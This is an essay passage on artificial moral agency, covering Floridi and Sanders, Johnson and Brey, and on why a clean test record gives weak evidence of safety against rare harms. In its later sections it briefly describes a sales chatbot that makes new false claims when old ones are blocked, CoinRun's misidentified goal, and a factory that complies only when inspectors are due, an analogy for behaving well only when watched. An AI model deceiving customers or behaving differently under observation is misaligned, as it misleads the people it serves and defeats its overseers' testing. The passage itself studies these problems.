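### Morality without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, went further and argued that a thing can be a moral agent without having mental states, free will or responsibility. They called this "mind-less morality". Something counts as an agent if it has three properties:

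- interactivity, meaning that it changes state in response to its surroundings;
- autonomy, meaning that it can also change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether something has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A user may think a program changes its own rules, while a programmer who can read the code sees it follow one fixed rule for learning.

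Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on what one can observe about an agent's actions. If the observable feature is the dose a hospital robot gives, the threshold might be the largest safe dose for each patient. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The definition also covers animals and organisations. It is attractive because a hospital can call a robot evil and take it out of service without first solving the problem of other minds. Calling the robot evil does not mean holding it responsible, because Floridi and Sanders treat responsibility as a separate question.

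*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses the same levels of abstraction to argue against this position. It distinguishes the user's view of a program from the designer's, and argues that if the program runs on a table of rules it cannot modify, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent. The designer is then fully responsible for what it does. A hospital that considered only the user's view might blame a robot and fail to investigate its designer.

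Johnson objects to the idea of artificial moral agents. She uses a traditional account on which an action has five elements: an internal mental state, an outward movement, a causal link from the first to the second, an effect in the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She thinks computers satisfy all but the first, because they have no mental states, and in particular no "intending to act", which she distinguishes from beliefs and desires. For example, John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary and the same wish to stop her, but only John picks up the gun, because only he forms an intention to act. Johnson thinks he forms it freely.

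This part of her case is weaker than it looks. She concedes that some computers may not be deterministic, but replies that we cannot know whether they are undetermined in the way people are. That uncertainty does not justify her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents in their own right, and neither does her account of freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

Her positive proposal does not depend on it. She calls computers "moral entities" because people design them to behave in particular ways and other people use them. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody intended that child's death, and the mine exploded without anyone operating it. But the explosion was not a natural event, because somebody designed the mine to go off whenever enough weight pressed on it and somebody else buried it in that field. She thinks the same is true of a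 program that learns better ways to break into computers as it runs. The designer, the user and the program all contribute to what happens, and she thinks moral evaluation should cover all three.

The two sides disagree more about the word "agent" than about the facts. Both think that machines can do morally important harm, and neither says that a machine must be responsible for it. Brey (2014) uses the term "moral factors", which might suit both sides, for things that have moral implications within a larger arrangement of people and objects. But the choice of word can affect what people do. If people call a mine the evil agent, digging it up may seem enough, whereas Johnson's description also directs attention to the people still making mines.

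### What a clean record leaves out

Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, an agent that has respected the threshold every time so far has done nothing that makes it evil. But a clean record is weak evidence of safety if the harm is rare. Suppose a hospital tests its robot on 1,000 deliveries and nobody is harmed. If each delivery has the same independent probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is above 5% unless *p* is greater than about 0.3%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the test therefore cannot rule out harm in up to three deliveries per thousand. In a hospital that makes 100,000 deliveries a year, a robot that passed could injure about 300 patients annually.

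As a shortcut in such cases, statisticians divide three by the number of harmless trials. The hospital would need about 300,000 deliveries without an accident to show with the same confidence that the robot harms no more than one patient in 100,000.

Francis and Karhu show how quickly rare events become likely as numbers grow. If a car has a 0.01% chance of ever getting into a certain kind of collision and a company sells 100,000 of them, the probability that none will have that collision is about 0.0045%, even though a programmer thinking about a single car might ignore the risk. A hospital robot that went wrong in 0.01% of deliveries would have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trial deliveries without an incident. Judged by actual results, it would be a good robot until the first injury and a bad one afterwards, although nothing about it had changed. Judging by expected results avoids this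 problem but requires an estimate of the probability of failure, and a clean record provides only an upper limit.

Even that limit holds only if future deliveries are like the ones in the test. The CoinRun program could have played a thousand levels with the coin at the right-hand end and reached it every time, and nobody could have learned from that record what it would do when the coin was somewhere else. Anyone who knew that the program was heading for the end of the level rather than the coin could have predicted the result. Similarly, a factory that treats its waste only when inspectors are due will have a spotless inspection record, and more inspections on the same timetable would not make that record more informative.

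Knowing an agent's aims helps us predict what it will do in situations that have not yet arisen. A shop that knows its chatbot will say anything to sell coats can expect the chatbot to make a new false claim once the shop blocks the old one. Using intentions this way involves no blame and does not require the agent to be conscious. It also matters to a consequentialist, who needs the best available estimate of what an agent will do.

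Predicting an agent's behaviour from its aim can go badly wrong if we misidentify the aim. Before the researchers moved the coin, the natural guess was that the program's aim was to reach it, and that guess would have led to a confident but wrong prediction. Knowing an agent's aim also doesn't help much in predicting accidents. A hospital robot that is trying to deliver the right drug will still misread a smudged label now and then, and the only way to find out how often is to count its errors.
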